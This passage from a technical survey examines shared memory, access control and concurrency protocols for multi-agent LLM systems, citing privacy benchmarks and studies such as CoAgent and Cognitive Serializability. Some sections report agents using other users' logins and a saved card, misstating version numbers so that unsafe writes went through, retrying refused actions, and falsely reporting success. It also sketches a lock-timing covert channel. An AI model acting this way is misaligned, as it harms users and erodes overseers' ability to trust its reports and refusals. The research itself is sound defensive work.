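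2. The system searches her private memories and, separately, the shared memories that pass a permission rule.
3. The agent answers using those memories and the resources it can open, such as databases.
4. A model turns the exchange into short fragments and rewrites them under a write policy, which can tell it to redact or anonymise details.
5. The system stores each fragment with its provenance, a fixed record of when the fragment arose, which user and agents contributed to it, and which resources they used.

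Permissions sit outside the memory, in two graphs that administrators can change at any time. One links users to agents, and the other links agents to resources. When agent a serves user u at time t, the rule for a fragment m is:

```
agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t)   and   resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t)
```

So Carla can see the fragment only if she currently has access to every agent that helped make it, and the agent now serving her has access to every resource used to make it. Suppose the finance agent consulted the payroll database to answer a question from Ben. Carla may use both the finance agent and a planning agent, but the planning agent can't open payroll, so the fragment can appear only when the finance agent serves her. If an administrator later revokes the finance agent's access to payroll, the fragment will stop appearing in that agent's results without anyone having to find and edit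 it.

The rule is weaker for information that a user types in. If Ben mentions a health problem to the agent, the information doesn't come from a database, so the fragment's set of resources is empty. An empty set is a subset of every set, so the fragment passes the second half of the rule for every agent. If it reaches the shared tier, anyone who may use the same agent can receive it. Ben's definition of "last year" would get through too, because Carla has the same rights to the hospital's agent and records as he does. In both cases, protection depends on the model that decides what to share and what to redact.

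A fragment based on an earlier fragment must also keep the earlier one's restrictions. Suppose the finance agent answers Carla from Ben's fragment without opening payroll again. The new fragment from Carla's session has to inherit "payroll" from the old one. If the system records only the databases the agent opened this time, the new fragment will contain payroll figures without the payroll restriction.

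Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o in three simulated settings. In the first, five users with full permissions asked questions about 609 news articles. Accuracy stayed above 90%, and sharing memory cut calls to the knowledge bases by up to 61% when half the questions overlapped. In the second, four business roles had unequal permissions. Sharing again reduced calls, but the questions were open-ended and had no correct answers to measure quality against. In the third, the researchers granted and then withdrew permissions over successive blocks of 100 science questions. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources that the graphs allowed at the time.

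That last result supports the permission graphs much more than it supports redaction, because the experimenters tracked which agents and resources people reached, not how often a shared fragment still contained a private detail. Rezazadeh and colleagues describe adherence to the permissions as provable but acknowledge that the language models can occasionally breach a policy.

Tracking provenance can cause a small deletion to erase many memories if each memory combines many sources. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records everything a model could see when it wrote a memory, so that deleting a source also makes the memories derived from it unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, when the model had summarised whole sessions, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8.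 When the model had summarised four turns at a time, the same deletion erased only 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7. Access limits should behave similarly, because a summary of a whole meeting has to carry every restriction that applied to any part of it. Memories that cover less are therefore easier to share.

### Sharing procedures but not preferences

Provenance can show that Carla is allowed to read a memory, but not that the memory suits her. Hu and colleagues built ShareMem to separate the part of an experience that helps others from the part that belongs to one person. It stores each user's preferences and experiences privately. After a task, a model writes a reusable lesson and replaces specific values with placeholders. A lesson about booking flights might tell the agent to check the traveller's preferred class without naming the class. A second model call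 then merges the accepted changes into a pool shared by all users.

When the agent serves Carla, it retrieves lessons from her collection and the pool. It looks up the missing values in her preferences, which it can search again while it works. The software fixes the user's identity for every preference search, so the agent cannot query Ben's preferences.

Hu and colleagues used four models and three sets of tasks to compare ShareMem with an otherwise similar system in which each user learned only from their own experience. On web navigation, sharing raised the percentage of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 points. On delivery, shopping and travel tasks, it raised average success by 1.3 to 2.5 points. On coding tasks spread over many sessions, it raised scores by 0.2 to 2.9 points out of 100.

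These gains are consistent but much smaller than the gain from knowing the user's preferences. With Qwen 3.6, for example, average success on the delivery, shopping and travel tasks rose from 7.0% with no memory to 26.9% with the user's own preferences. Adding the user's own experiences left it at 26.9%, and adding other people's brought it to 29.1%.

Giving agents other users' preferences as well as their experiences usually made the agents perform worse, even when labels showed whose preferences they were. Average scores were lower than ShareMem's for all four models on both sets of tasks where the researchers tried it. On the coding tasks, Gemma 4 scored 50.1 with everyone's experiences and preferences and 56.9 with only the user's own preferences, so the harm from other users' preferences outweighed the benefit of shared experience. ShareMem avoids most of this harm by keeping each user's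 preferences from other users' agents, but it still depends on a model to remove preferences from the shared lessons. If the model writes "book business class" where it should have left a slot for the user's preference, every user's agent can retrieve the mistake.

### What the code enforces and what the model decides

Each of these designs combines a limit that a program enforces with a decision that a person or, often, a model has to make. *AIM* (2026), for instance, automatically classifies memories by privacy and uses an index to enforce access. Even if the index always applies its rule correctly, it can still release a secret that the classifier has marked as shared.

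| Design | Enforced by code | Left to a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores | Which store the agent can open | Nothing, as long as people share no records |
| Ownership filter | Which labelled records a search returns | Whether each label is right |
| Collaborative Memory | Which agents and resources a reader must have access to | What to share and what to redact |
| *AIM* | Which classified records the index returns | Whether a record is private |
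| ShareMem | Whose preferences the agent can search | Whether a shared lesson still contains a preference |
| Sharing by type of content | Which types of content enter a shared workspace | Whether the code and settings suit the next user |

If a program checks ownership on every route, one can inspect it and expect it to treat the next request the same way, but a model that leaked nothing in 500 trials may still leak something when a request is worded differently. Wang and colleagues warn that MIXUA's low leakage rates in tests do not justify running a shared memory without access control and a privacy review. They would also require people's consent before the system shares what it learned from them, and a way for people to inspect and delete it.

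### How well models keep information to the right people

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) measures the part of this work that falls to the model. It uses 265 workplace scenarios, such as assigning tickets or discharging a hospital patient, in which several people share a system of agents. Each fact has two labels, one for whether it should affect the task and one for which people may know it. For example, the agent needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but should not pass on that the reason is a medical appointment. Every task can be solved correctly without violating either label, and none of the users tries to extract information.

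The researchers ran eight models in three arrangements, with a strong instruction to protect privacy and no lasting memory. In the first arrangement, a single agent could see everything. In the other two, each person had an agent with only that person's information, and the agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly. The table gives the average across models for the first measure, then the results for Claude Fable 5.1, which completed the most tasks in all three arrangements.

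| Arrangement | Inappropriate facts passed on, average of eight models | Same, Fable 5.1 | Hidden facts that reached the wrong person, Fable 5.1 | Needed facts found, Fable 5.1 | Tasks completed correctly, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 36.8% | 40.3% | 100% by definition | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Separate agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 18.1% | 13.0% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
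| Separate agents in direct contact | 19.0% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |

Gupta and colleagues count every hidden fact as exposed when all users deal with one agent that can see everything, whatever the agent tells them, so the 100% figure follows from this rule, not from the model's behavior. The rates for the other arrangements are measured, though somewhat high, because a fact counts as leaked if it leaked in any of three runs. Splitting up the information clearly reduced leaks, partly because less information moved at all. The agents also missed more of the facts they needed.

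Gupta and colleagues tested separate GPT-5.6 Sol agents that contacted each other directly, then gave each agent a private memory store and added one store that every agent could read and write. With this memory, the share of needed facts that the agents found rose by 14 to 25 percentage points. They also sent each other fewer messages, and those messages contained fewer inappropriate facts. But the share of hidden facts that reached someone who should not have them rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy, because the agents wrote those facts into the shared store. A program with the correct labels could have blocked these writes, so the result reflects the model's poor decisions about where to store facts and does not measure how well access control works.

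Models mostly withheld facts that had nothing to do with the task. When one agent served everyone, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of the unrelated personal facts, but 35.7% of the private details attached to something useful, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that only looked relevant. A filter on the agent's output reduced inappropriate disclosures from about 25% to 6%, but also reduced the share of needed facts that got through from 97% to 78%.

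Even people don't always agree on who should know what. Human annotators matched the researchers' labels in 80.6% of cases for who may see a fact and in 86.5% for what should affect the task. An access rule still has to give a definite answer when annotators and researchers disagree.

*GateMem* (2026) also tests deletion. Its 91 long episodes involve several people, and its 2,218 hidden checkpoints test whether an agent answers permitted questions, refuses forbidden ones and stops revealing what someone has asked it to delete. Agents that retrieved from a memory store still revealed some forbidden or deleted information, and methods that did well on one of the three goals tended to do worse on another.

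### Owner labels that the model has to respect

A program can follow a label as an instruction, while a model may treat it only as a hint. In tests by So and colleagues, naming the owner inside a note almost eliminated the use of other people's logins, but the label's form mattered greatly. When they added the owner's name in brackets at the end of a login record, misuse fell from 28 of 35 runs to none for Grok 4.7 and from 33 to 10 for GPT-6 Sol, but only from 31 to 28 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 30 to 28 for the open model gpt-oss-120b. Adding a warning that earlier sessions had sometimes served other users reduced misuse to 16 runs for Sonnet and 23 for gpt-oss.

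In one run, DeepSeek Flash ignored such a label and bought the requested earbuds with another person's saved card. The purchase passed all nine checks for task success. Agents also seldom noticed whose account they had entered. After logging in with someone else's details, DeepSeek looked at the account's profile in 12 of 98 runs, and Sonnet in 5 of 116.

Retrieving fewer notes could make an agent more likely to use the wrong login. A study by So and colleagues presented notes from the shared store as the current user's own records. DeepSeek used the wrong login in 8 of 60 runs when it saw the top five notes, but in 34 to 36 of 60 when it saw only the first, because it had no other note to compare with the wrong one. When the first note instead named its owner and described an earlier session, DeepSeek never used the wrong login and completed 44 tasks instead of 26.

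When the memory contained only the user's own logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks if the notes named the owner. So and colleagues recommend owner names as a second layer behind access control, and their results support that order. A filter that keeps Ben's password out of Carla's prompt protects him whichever model is used, while the bracketed label protected people when the model was Grok but hardly at all when it was gpt-oss.

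### When keeping a serial order reveals someone's activity

Access limits can also conflict with serializability, as researchers who built databases for classified data found decades ago. In these multilevel databases, a transaction with high clearance is allowed to read low-level data, but low-level users must not learn anything about its activity.

Suppose Ana is a manager planning redundancies in secret, and Ben is on her team. Her run reads the team's rota, which Ben may edit. Under two-phase locking, her run holds a read lock on the rota, so Ben's edit has to wait:

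`r1(rota)   T2 asks to write rota and waits   c1   w2(rota)   c2`

The history is serializable, and Ben never sees any of Ana's data. But if we delete Ana's run, as the test for noninterference requires, Ben's edit goes through at once. He can therefore infer from the delay that someone is reading the rota. An agent can hold a lock for minutes while it generates text, so he could notice the delay without measuring anything.

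In *Orange Locking* (1992), McDermott and Jajodia describe how someone could exploit this deliberately. Malicious code in a high-level transaction repeatedly locks and unlocks an agreed item while a low-level program tries to write to it. Each attempt conveys one bit, depending on whether it is delayed, so the code can leak a secret without writing it anywhere the low-level program can read. Optimistic methods can have the same weakness. If the database aborts Ben's run because of something Ana's run read, the abort sends a signal from Ana's run to Ben's. *Database Concurrency Control in Multilevel Secure Database Management Systems* defines security against such signals in terms of noninterference. It examines several existing methods for scheduling transactions and finds many of them insecure.

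McDermott and Jajodia's solution is to make the high-level transaction give way every time. In the simplest version:

1. Ana's run takes a read lock on the rota as usual.
2. When Ben's run asks to write, the database grants the request immediately and marks Ana's lock "orange", meaning that her reading may be out of date.
3. Ana's run aborts and starts again with the new rota.

Ben's run behaves exactly as it would without Ana's, and the committed transactions remain serializable. McDermott and Jajodia also proposed variations that avoid some of the restarts, but later researchers found that these could produce non-serializable histories.

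So the two guarantees are compatible if one side always yields, which works because information may flow only from Ben's level to Ana's. Among colleagues who can read each other's notes anyway, a short delay usually reveals little. A delay matters more under controlled release, where Ben is supposed to learn of Ana's work only after someone has reviewed it, because the delay reaches him without review.

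The high-level user bears the delays. McDermott and Jajodia warn that performance is poor when many transactions compete for the same items, and that repeated low-level writes can keep forcing a high-level transaction to restart. For an agent, each restart discards whatever the model has generated since it read the note. If Ben's team edits the rota every two minutes and Ana's run needs three minutes, her run may never finish.

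## Keeping a serial order while the model is thinking

In the rota example, Ana's run had to keep restarting to preserve secrecy, but agents face much the same problem even when nothing is secret. The standard ways of guaranteeing a serial order all make some transaction wait or start again when two conflict. This is tolerable in databases because their transactions are short.

### Locking, validation and snapshots

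Two-phase locking keeps a serial order by making runs wait. A run takes a shared lock on an item before reading it and an exclusive lock before writing it, and it normally keeps every lock until it commits. Several runs can hold a shared lock on the same item, but while one run holds an exclusive lock, no other run can hold a lock on that item. A run's lock point is the moment it acquires its last lock, and the serial order follows the order of the lock points. If Ana's run and Ben's run conflict over a note, the run that requests its lock second has to wait for the other to commit, so its lock point is later.

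Waiting can end in deadlock. Take the team's release note, which both runs read before writing back a new version:

`r1(note)  r2(note)  T1 asks to write and waits for T2  T2 asks to write and waits for T1`

Neither run can continue until the database aborts one of them, undoes any writes it made and restarts it. The restarted run then reads the other's version, so the note keeps both edits.

Optimistic validation lets every run proceed and checks for conflicts at the end. Each run records what it has read (its read set) and keeps its writes in a private buffer. When it tries to commit, the database checks whether another run has since committed a change to anything in the read set. If nothing has changed, the buffered writes take effect together. Otherwise the run discards its buffer and starts again. The serial order is the order of successful commits. If Ben's run commits its backup step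 first, Ana's run fails the check and repeats its work from the new note.

Serializable snapshot isolation adds a check to snapshot isolation. The database tracks read-write arrows between overlapping runs. Every non-serializable history that snapshot isolation permits contains a run with one such arrow coming in and another going out, so the database aborts a run when it detects that pattern. In the example of Friday cover, Ana's run read Ben's entry before his run changed it, and Ben's run read hers before her run changed it. Both runs fit the pattern, so the database aborts one. When that run is retried, it reads that only one person is left. The pattern can also occur without a full cycle, so this method sometimes aborts a harmless run. PostgreSQL uses it for its serializable level.

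### What long generation and broad reading do to these protocols

*Position* (2026), which urges builders of multi-agent systems to take concurrency control more seriously, contrasts database transactions, which take microseconds, with model generation, which takes seconds to minutes. It argues that with generation this slow, locks block other agents for too long, while optimistic control wastes a lot of computation whenever a run aborts. It suggests remedies including interruptible generation and rolling back the model's stored intermediate state, so that an agent doesn't always have to start over after a conflict.

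Agents also read widely. They search entire code repositories and list everything in a system before they decide what matters, and each extra item is one more that somebody else may change. Suppose that each note in a team's memory changes once in an eight-hour day, at a random time and independently of the others. If a run reads n notes and then works for t minutes, the chance that at least one of them changes in the meantime is:

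`P(conflict) = 1 − exp(−n × t / 480)`

The chance is 0.6% for one note and three minutes, 22% for 40 notes and three minutes, and 57% for 40 notes and ten minutes. For a database program that reads the same 40 notes and finishes in five milliseconds, it is about seven in a million. These figures are invented, but they show why a protocol that rarely aborts a database transaction could abort an agent several times a day.

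Effects outside the database are also a problem for both protocols. Optimistic validation relies on the private buffer, which an agent repairing a live server can't use because it has to see whether each change worked before choosing the next. Locking lets changes take effect at once, but after a deadlock the system has to undo the victim's work, which may include a sent email. A run that only reads and writes memory fits both protocols, because a memory store can hold back a draft note or restore an old one.

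### Khan's measurements

Khan measured how much overhead this adds on the planning, editing and support workloads described earlier. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each ran 900 sessions, divided among no control, locking and a snapshot-based check.

Locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no control on GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as much on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both increases were largest in the support workflow, where the average cost of a session rose from 0.32 to 0.52 cents on GPT-4o and from 1.24 to 2.77 cents on Claude. The median session on Claude also took twice as long, 21.4 seconds instead of 10.5. Locking added little or nothing in the other two workloads.

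The snapshot-based check cost about the same as no control in all six comparisons. In a later, more sensitive analysis that paired sessions with the same random seed, the check used about 8% more tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) when one agent planned and another carried out the plan. The 8% comes from 270 sessions with simulated tools, in which the program aborted 5% of commits at random instead of waiting for real conflicts, so it is roughly the extra token use caused by an assumed abort rate.

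A further experiment with GPT-4o mini is more informative, because Khan varied how many agents competed and over how many items. Across 155 paired sessions, the extra tokens followed a straight line:

`extra tokens ≈ 0.1% + 108% × abort rate`

So each abort added about one more generation, and there was no sign that the overhead grew out of proportion as conflicts became common. At an abort rate of 9%, the lowest in the experiment, the overhead was about 10%. Locking used hardly any extra tokens in this experiment, but by Khan's estimate it took several times as long with 16 agents, because they had to wait for one another.

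The snapshot-based check let stale results through in 3% of support sessions because by default it examines only operations that write. Those sessions reported success, so the errors are missing from both the cost figures and the abort count. Khan's stricter mode also checks read-only operations, and a machine-checked proof shows that it prevents stale generation. But the main cost comparison gives the default mode's 97% success rate, so it probably doesn't show what the stricter mode would cost.

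Khan's names for these methods can also be misleading. The snapshot-based check compares a run's read set with what others have committed, so it is closer to optimistic validation than to PostgreSQL's arrow-tracking. The locking runtime drops any operation that can't get a lock, rather than making it wait, and it dropped 285 operations this way across 700 scripted runs. When the editor and reviewer shared a document, both forms of control discarded the reviewer's update in every session. Control appeared to add little overhead partly because the agents never redid the lost work.

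### CoAgent's Kubernetes example

*CoAgent*, published in June 2026, criticizes the classical protocols much more harshly and proposes a replacement. It begins with two agents working on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together to run software. A faulty update has left three services, including one called geo, running a bad version. The first agent has to find every affected service and restore the right version. The second has to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that is supposed to match geo and will later receive a small share of real traffic.

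With T1 as the repair and T2 as the canary task, the run went wrong like this:

`r1(all services)  r2(geo=bad)  w2(canary=bad)  w1(geo=good)`

The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed, which gives an arrow from T1 to T2. The canary agent read geo's version before the repair, which gives an arrow from T2 to T1 and completes a cycle. In either serial order the canary would have ended up with the good version, because either the canary agent would have copied the repaired geo or the repair agent would have found the canary and fixed it too. Instead, both agents reported success and left behind a canary with the known fault. It had no running copies yet, so no alarm would sound until it began serving real users at release.

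Telling the agents to change different things would not have helped, since they already did. A better model would not have helped either, because each agent acted correctly on what it had read.

### An order fixed at launch

CoAgent's protocol gives each agent a rank when it starts, and the final result has to match a run in which the agents went one at a time in order of rank. The software sits between the agents and their tools and applies four rules:

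1. **Filtered reads.** An agent sees its own writes and those of lower-ranked agents, but not those of higher-ranked ones. To arrange this, the software keeps old copies of files or saved results of earlier queries. If neither will do, it temporarily undoes the later changes.
2. **Notification.** If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the software adds a message with the new value to the higher-ranked agent's context. The model then decides whether the change matters and, if it does, corrects the affected steps.
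3. **Undo.** Every tool that changes something comes with a way of reversing it. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves its structure and contents. If a lower-ranked write arrives late, the software can undo the higher-ranked writes, apply the late one and put things back in order.
4. **Holding.** A tool with no undo, such as one that sends email or makes a payment, has to wait until every lower-ranked agent has committed.

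Notifications go only from lower to higher ranks because two-way notification might never end. Suppose x and y both start at 8, and one agent has to set x to half of y while the other has to set y to half of x. Both write 4. If each is then notified of the other's write, the first corrects x to 2, the second corrects y to 1, and they keep halving the values. With one-way notification, the first agent leaves x at 4, and the second is notified, changes y to 2 and stops. Running the first agent and then the second would have given the same result.

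The designers prove that the outcome is serializable, but only under three assumptions. Each agent must be able to do its task correctly when it works alone. Every action must go through a registered tool whose declared reads and writes are accurate. And an agent that receives a notification must correctly judge which of its steps the change affects, a judgment that locking does not require from the model.

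An agent that types free-form commands has no declared tools, so the designers added a second agent that writes them on request. Over 71 cluster tasks, the second agent built 25 tools, half of them within the first 13 tasks, and all 12 tools that made changes had a working undo. The agent using these tools completed 63 tasks in 80% of the time taken by an agent using plain commands, which completed 45. This shows that the tools are practical to build and that they helped. The tasks did not compete with one another, so these results provide little evidence about concurrency.

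The designers had several agents of one organisation in mind. A service with separate users would raise two further problems. A notification gives one user's new value to another user's agent, so it has to pass the same access filter as any other read. Holding could also be slow. If Ana's refund has to wait for every agent that started before hers, a colleague's unrelated two-hour job could delay it by two hours.

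### Ten workloads and what a 5% error rate implies

*CoAgent* compares the protocols on ten workloads, five from a simulated office and five from live clusters. Each workload pairs an existing task with a new one that is sure to conflict with it. Every workload ran ten times under each protocol with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fairly cheap model, and a run counted as correct if its result matched either serial order of the two tasks.

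Without coordination, 13% of runs passed, and runs took about two-thirds as long as serial execution, in which agents run one after the other. CoAgent came within 5% of serial correctness and was 1.4 times as fast as serial execution, with 1.15 times the tokens. Two-phase locking was only 1.04 times as fast as serial execution, with 0.81 deadlocks per run. Optimistic validation ran at 0.93 times the speed of serial execution and used 1.83 times the tokens because agents aborted 0.95 times per run.

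The canary workload shows where the time went.

| Method | Time | Canary at the end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s | Good version | The agents never overlapped |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Bad version | Neither agent noticed the conflict |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Good version | The agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and the canary agent started again |
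| Optimistic validation | 63.7 s | Good version | The canary agent failed its check and discarded about 32 seconds of work |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good version | The canary agent changed one setting, 6.4 seconds after the repair |

The canary agent failed under optimistic validation because it had begun by listing the whole cluster, so all three repairs changed data in its read set, although only one mattered to its task. The notification identified that repair, which the abort did not, so the agent could keep the rest of its work.

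In five of the 100 CoAgent runs, the agent received its notification but misjudged whether the change was relevant. That sounds like a small number, and for a single conflict it may be. A busy agent on a shared store could receive many notifications in a day, though. If each carries a 5% chance of a wrong judgment and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 20 notifications is:

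`1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64`

So an agent that handles 20 notifications would more likely than not get at least one wrong, and the run containing the error would no longer be guaranteed a serial order. This estimate is rough, because five errors in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1.6% to 11.3%, which would put the chance of at least one error between 28% and 91%. The 5% is also a rate per run, and some runs may have involved more than one notification. Errors probably aren't independent either, since a model that misreads one kind of change is likely to misread similar changes, which would concentrate the errors in certain tasks. The designers expect stronger models to do better, which seems likely, but they tested only this model on the ten workloads.

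### Why the two studies disagree

Khan concludes that control is affordable, while *CoAgent* concludes that the classical methods give up nearly all the benefit of concurrency. Much of this difference arises because Khan compares against runs with no control and *CoAgent* compares against serial execution. Uncoordinated runs in the *CoAgent* tests were about 1.5 times as fast as serial ones, so locking took roughly 1.4 times as long as no control (1.5 divided by locking's speedup of 1.04), and optimistic validation took about 1.6 times as long. Those ratios are not far from Khan's 1.6 and 2.3, although Khan's measure money rather than time.

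The workloads differ too. CoAgent's designers chose tasks that collide in every run, while Khan's planning workload had almost no conflicts and the agents in a session took turns. The abort rate accounts for much of the remaining difference. CoAgent's runs had two agents each, so 0.95 aborts per run is a little under half an abort per agent. At that rate, Khan's straight line predicts about 51% more tokens, while the measured increase was 83%. The line therefore underestimates the extra tokens per abort here, perhaps because these agents lost a whole multi-step task instead of one generation, but its prediction is roughly the right size.

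The two studies also handle conflicts differently. In the CoAgent tests, the losing agent had to restart and finish its task, and the run counted only if the final state was right. Khan's runtimes could drop an operation and move on, and Khan checked for stale reads but not whether the work was finished. When conflicts are frequent, the CoAgent figures are closer to what users would experience, because users want both tasks done. If conflicts are rare, as they may be among colleagues who seldom touch the same notes, Khan's results suggest that optimistic control would add little overhead.

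### Locking only after the model has finished

A system can avoid holding locks during generation by letting the model finish first and then doing the database work in one short transaction. Zheng and colleagues tested this in PostgreSQL, in the same infrastructure experiments where version checks had blocked harmless changes. After the agent chose an action, the program read the current record, checked the stated safety conditions and wrote the result. This took a median of 0.68 milliseconds at PostgreSQL's serializable level and 0.52 milliseconds with a lock on the record. The serializable version had to retry whenever the record changed during the transaction, but a retry repeated only the transaction, not the generation.

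The database tracks the fresh read instead of the old one, so the transaction protects only the conditions that the program checks. If the model's text depended on other data it had read, the transaction will not detect whether that data has changed.

The program should also keep track of which version the model read, because the model may misreport it. When Zheng and colleagues let the agent state the version number in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some models gave a different number from the one they had read, and sometimes the check passed because the record had just advanced to that number. With Phi-4-mini, a small model that misstated the version in 44% of its proposals, 14.7% of decisions led to unsafe writes. When the program stored the version instead, there were no unsafe writes under the same conditions. Similarly, a developer who uses Anthropic's fingerprint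 check should store the fingerprint in the program rather than ask the model to copy it.

An agent may retry an action after it has been refused. Zheng and colleagues blocked an action that had become unsafe and gave four small open models different explanations. The agents tried to repeat the action 48% of the time when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a copy of the data that might be out of date. The rate fell to 27% when they were shown the current data, to 5% when the message also explained that a safety condition had failed, and to 2% when it named the condition. Optimistic control depends on retries, so the wording of a refusal can affect how much work is wasted. The wording can't replace the check, because some agents tried again with every version of the message.

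### Cognitive Serializability

He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, extend the short final transaction to everything the model read. In their example, an agent that orders supplies reads the stock level from a database, a supplier's certificate from another organisation, a spending policy and a manager's approval. Any of these can change during generation, and the database controls only the stock level. PostgreSQL's serializable level would accept an order based on a withdrawn certificate, because the database has no record that the order depended on it.

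He and Yu call their stricter guarantee Cognitive Serializability. Besides an ordinary serial order in the database, it requires a single moment at which every recorded input still had the value that the model saw. The protocol works as follows:

1. **Capture.** Trusted software stands between the model and all its sources, and records every value it passes on. For a certificate it records both the document and the fact that this was the supplier's current certificate, because a document can stay the same while its issuer replaces it with a new one.
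2. **Seal.** The model proposes an operation, such as an order for 60 units. Trusted software works out the exact change to the database, bundles it with the recorded inputs and the policy, and fixes the bundle with a cryptographic fingerprint. Nobody can alter it afterwards without detection.
3. **Guard.** A short database transaction locks everything the order depends on or will change, before reading any of it. All transactions take these locks in the same fixed order, which prevents deadlock among them.
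4. **Reserve.** For inputs held elsewhere, the system asks the issuer for a signed promise to keep the value unchanged until the order commits.
5. **Check and commit.** If every input and the policy are the same as when the model read them, the order and a receipt commit together. Otherwise the system rejects the order.
6. **Update the agent's beliefs.** A note such as "order placed" stays tentative until the receipt arrives, so the agent doesn't act on an order that failed.

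This would stop the hotel booking for 14 June, which ordinary serializability allowed. The booking would fail at step 5 because the date the model had read no longer matched the record. The booking would have to go through the same gate. PostgreSQL can't take back a message to a hotel, so the protocol stores the outgoing message with the receipt and sends it only after the commit.

The guards work only if everyone who can change the data uses them. Zheng and colleagues tested what happens otherwise by having one program delete a file while another added a reference to it. The deleting program first checked that the file had no references, but in all 100 trials where the two programs overlapped, it still deleted a file that had just gained one. Once both programs had to lock the file's record first, this never happened, and the median deletion time rose only from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

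Complete capture may be harder. According to *CoAgent*, an earlier system that reconstructed agents' reads from their web traffic missed 74% of the reads in a set of coding tasks. In He and Yu's system, the agent can read only through the recording software, so its reads don't have to be reconstructed. Their guarantee excludes what the model learned in training, and they prove that no gate can make up for a difference it cannot observe.

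Reservations can block other users. If the network fails just as Ana's order commits, the issuer may not know whether the order went through, so the protocol forbids it to release the reservation on a timeout. Until the issuer has proof of the outcome, Ben might be unable to change the policy or certificate that Ana's order depended on. He and Yu accept this because they prefer a blocked system to an unjustified order.

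### Rechecking the effect instead of the inputs

Like a version check, the strict guarantee causes a rejection when any input changes, even if the change is harmless. The problem may be worse for agents that read broadly, because the software has to count everything it showed the model as an input, whether or not the model used it. In the earlier calculation, an agent that read 40 notes and worked for three minutes would fail 22% of the time.

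He and Yu therefore offer a weaker profile, which they call Effect-Compatible Cognitive Admission. When inputs have changed, the system can still accept the order. It holds all the current values fixed while it checks the order as a whole against a rule. If 60 units still fit within the current budget under the current policy, the order goes through. This guarantees only that the order satisfies the rule now, not that the model would have proposed the same order from the new information.

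| | Cognitive Serializability | Weaker profile |
|---|---|---|
| What must hold at commit | Every recorded input and the policy are as the model saw them | The proposed change passes a rule applied to current inputs and policy |
| A harmless change to an input | Rejects the proposal | Accepts it if the rule allows |
| What somebody has to write in advance | A complete list of sources and guards | The same, plus a correct rule for each kind of operation |

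The rule has to evaluate all the values together, because changes that are harmless individually can cause harm when combined. The weaker profile's safety depends on this rule being correct, and He and Yu's own example of it contains an error.

### The 28 test histories

He and Yu built a prototype on PostgreSQL 16 and tested it with 28 prepared histories, each run 100 times. Seven change an input or leave one out. Most of the others test tampering, lost replies, repeated requests and misuse of the signed promises. In one history, a supplier's certificate file stays the same while the issuer replaces it with a newer certificate. Ordinary serializable PostgreSQL accepted the order every time, and the strict profile rejected it every time. In another, the reply to a successful commit is lost, and the retry finds the existing receipt instead of placing a second order.

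He and Yu report that both profiles accepted and rejected all 28 histories as specified, with no unjustified commit. One history contradicts this. It concerns an order for 60 units, made when existing exposure was 20 and the limit was 100. By the time of the commit, exposure has risen to 45 and the limit has fallen to 80. In explaining why the rule must look at both values together, He and Yu correctly say that 60 + 45 ≤ 80 is false, since the sum is 105. Their results table lists the same case, reports that the weaker profile accepted the order in 100% of runs, and gives as the reason that 60 + 45 ≤ 80 holds. (The explanation has a slip of its own. It says the order might still have been valid if only exposure had risen, but 105 is also above the original limit of 100.)

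If the table is accurate, the prototype accepted an order 25 units over the limit in every run, and the test counted this as a success because its expected answer was wrong. If the table has the wrong numbers, it doesn't show what the prototype did in the case the text describes. Either way, the results do not support full conformance for the weaker profile. A score of 27 out of 28 would understate the problem, because this is the only history that tests the joint rule by changing two numerical inputs together. The strict profile's result on this history stands, because it rejected the order in every run, as it should whenever an input changes.

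The commit procedure added 3.22 milliseconds on average: 1.14 for taking the locks, 1.18 for checking the signed promises, 0.41 for verifying the sealed bundle and 0.49 for writing the receipt. The average is plausible, but the reported 99th percentile of 8.41 milliseconds is less reliable. It is exactly the sum of the 99th percentiles of the four steps. Percentiles don't normally add up like that, so He and Yu may have calculated the total instead of measuring it. The issuers' servers were also on a fast local network. A promise from a distant organisation would take longer to obtain, and the database would hold its locks in the meantime.

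He and Yu compare the 3.22 milliseconds with the time an agent spends reasoning, an average of 1.4 seconds in their simulation, and conclude that the overhead is below 0.5%. This comparison leaves out the generations wasted when proposals are rejected. When they changed inputs during 20% of transactions, the strict profile committed 80.1% of proposals and the weaker profile 92.8%. If agents retry until they succeed and face the same odds each time, the strict profile needs about 1.25 generations for each commit. The extra quarter of a generation takes about 350 milliseconds, more than a hundred times as long as the commit procedure. For an agent that generates for three minutes, the same rejection rate would add about 45 seconds to each committed result.

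## What serializability means when the records are sentences

The protocols for keeping a serial order require a program that can list what each run read and wrote, but the program does not have to interpret the records. When two runs rewrite the team's release note from the same old version, the precedence graph has a cycle whether the note holds a number or a page of advice, so the database can reject the second write without interpreting the text. *CoAgent* makes the same point about agents in general. An agent's visible actions are still a sequence of reads and writes on shared objects, so two-phase locking and optimistic validation remain correct for agents even where they perform badly.

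Serializability therefore still applies in any store where notes have identifiers and versions. It is harder to enforce when agents find notes by similarity, and it guarantees less when a model merges notes, when a rule exists only in the notes' prose, or when the model's output is random.

### A similarity search depends on notes it does not return

Suppose Ana's run searches the memory for notes about refunds and asks for the two best matches. It gets A, with a score of 0.82, and B, with 0.79. While the model is generating, Ben's run stores a note C that would score 0.80 against the same query:

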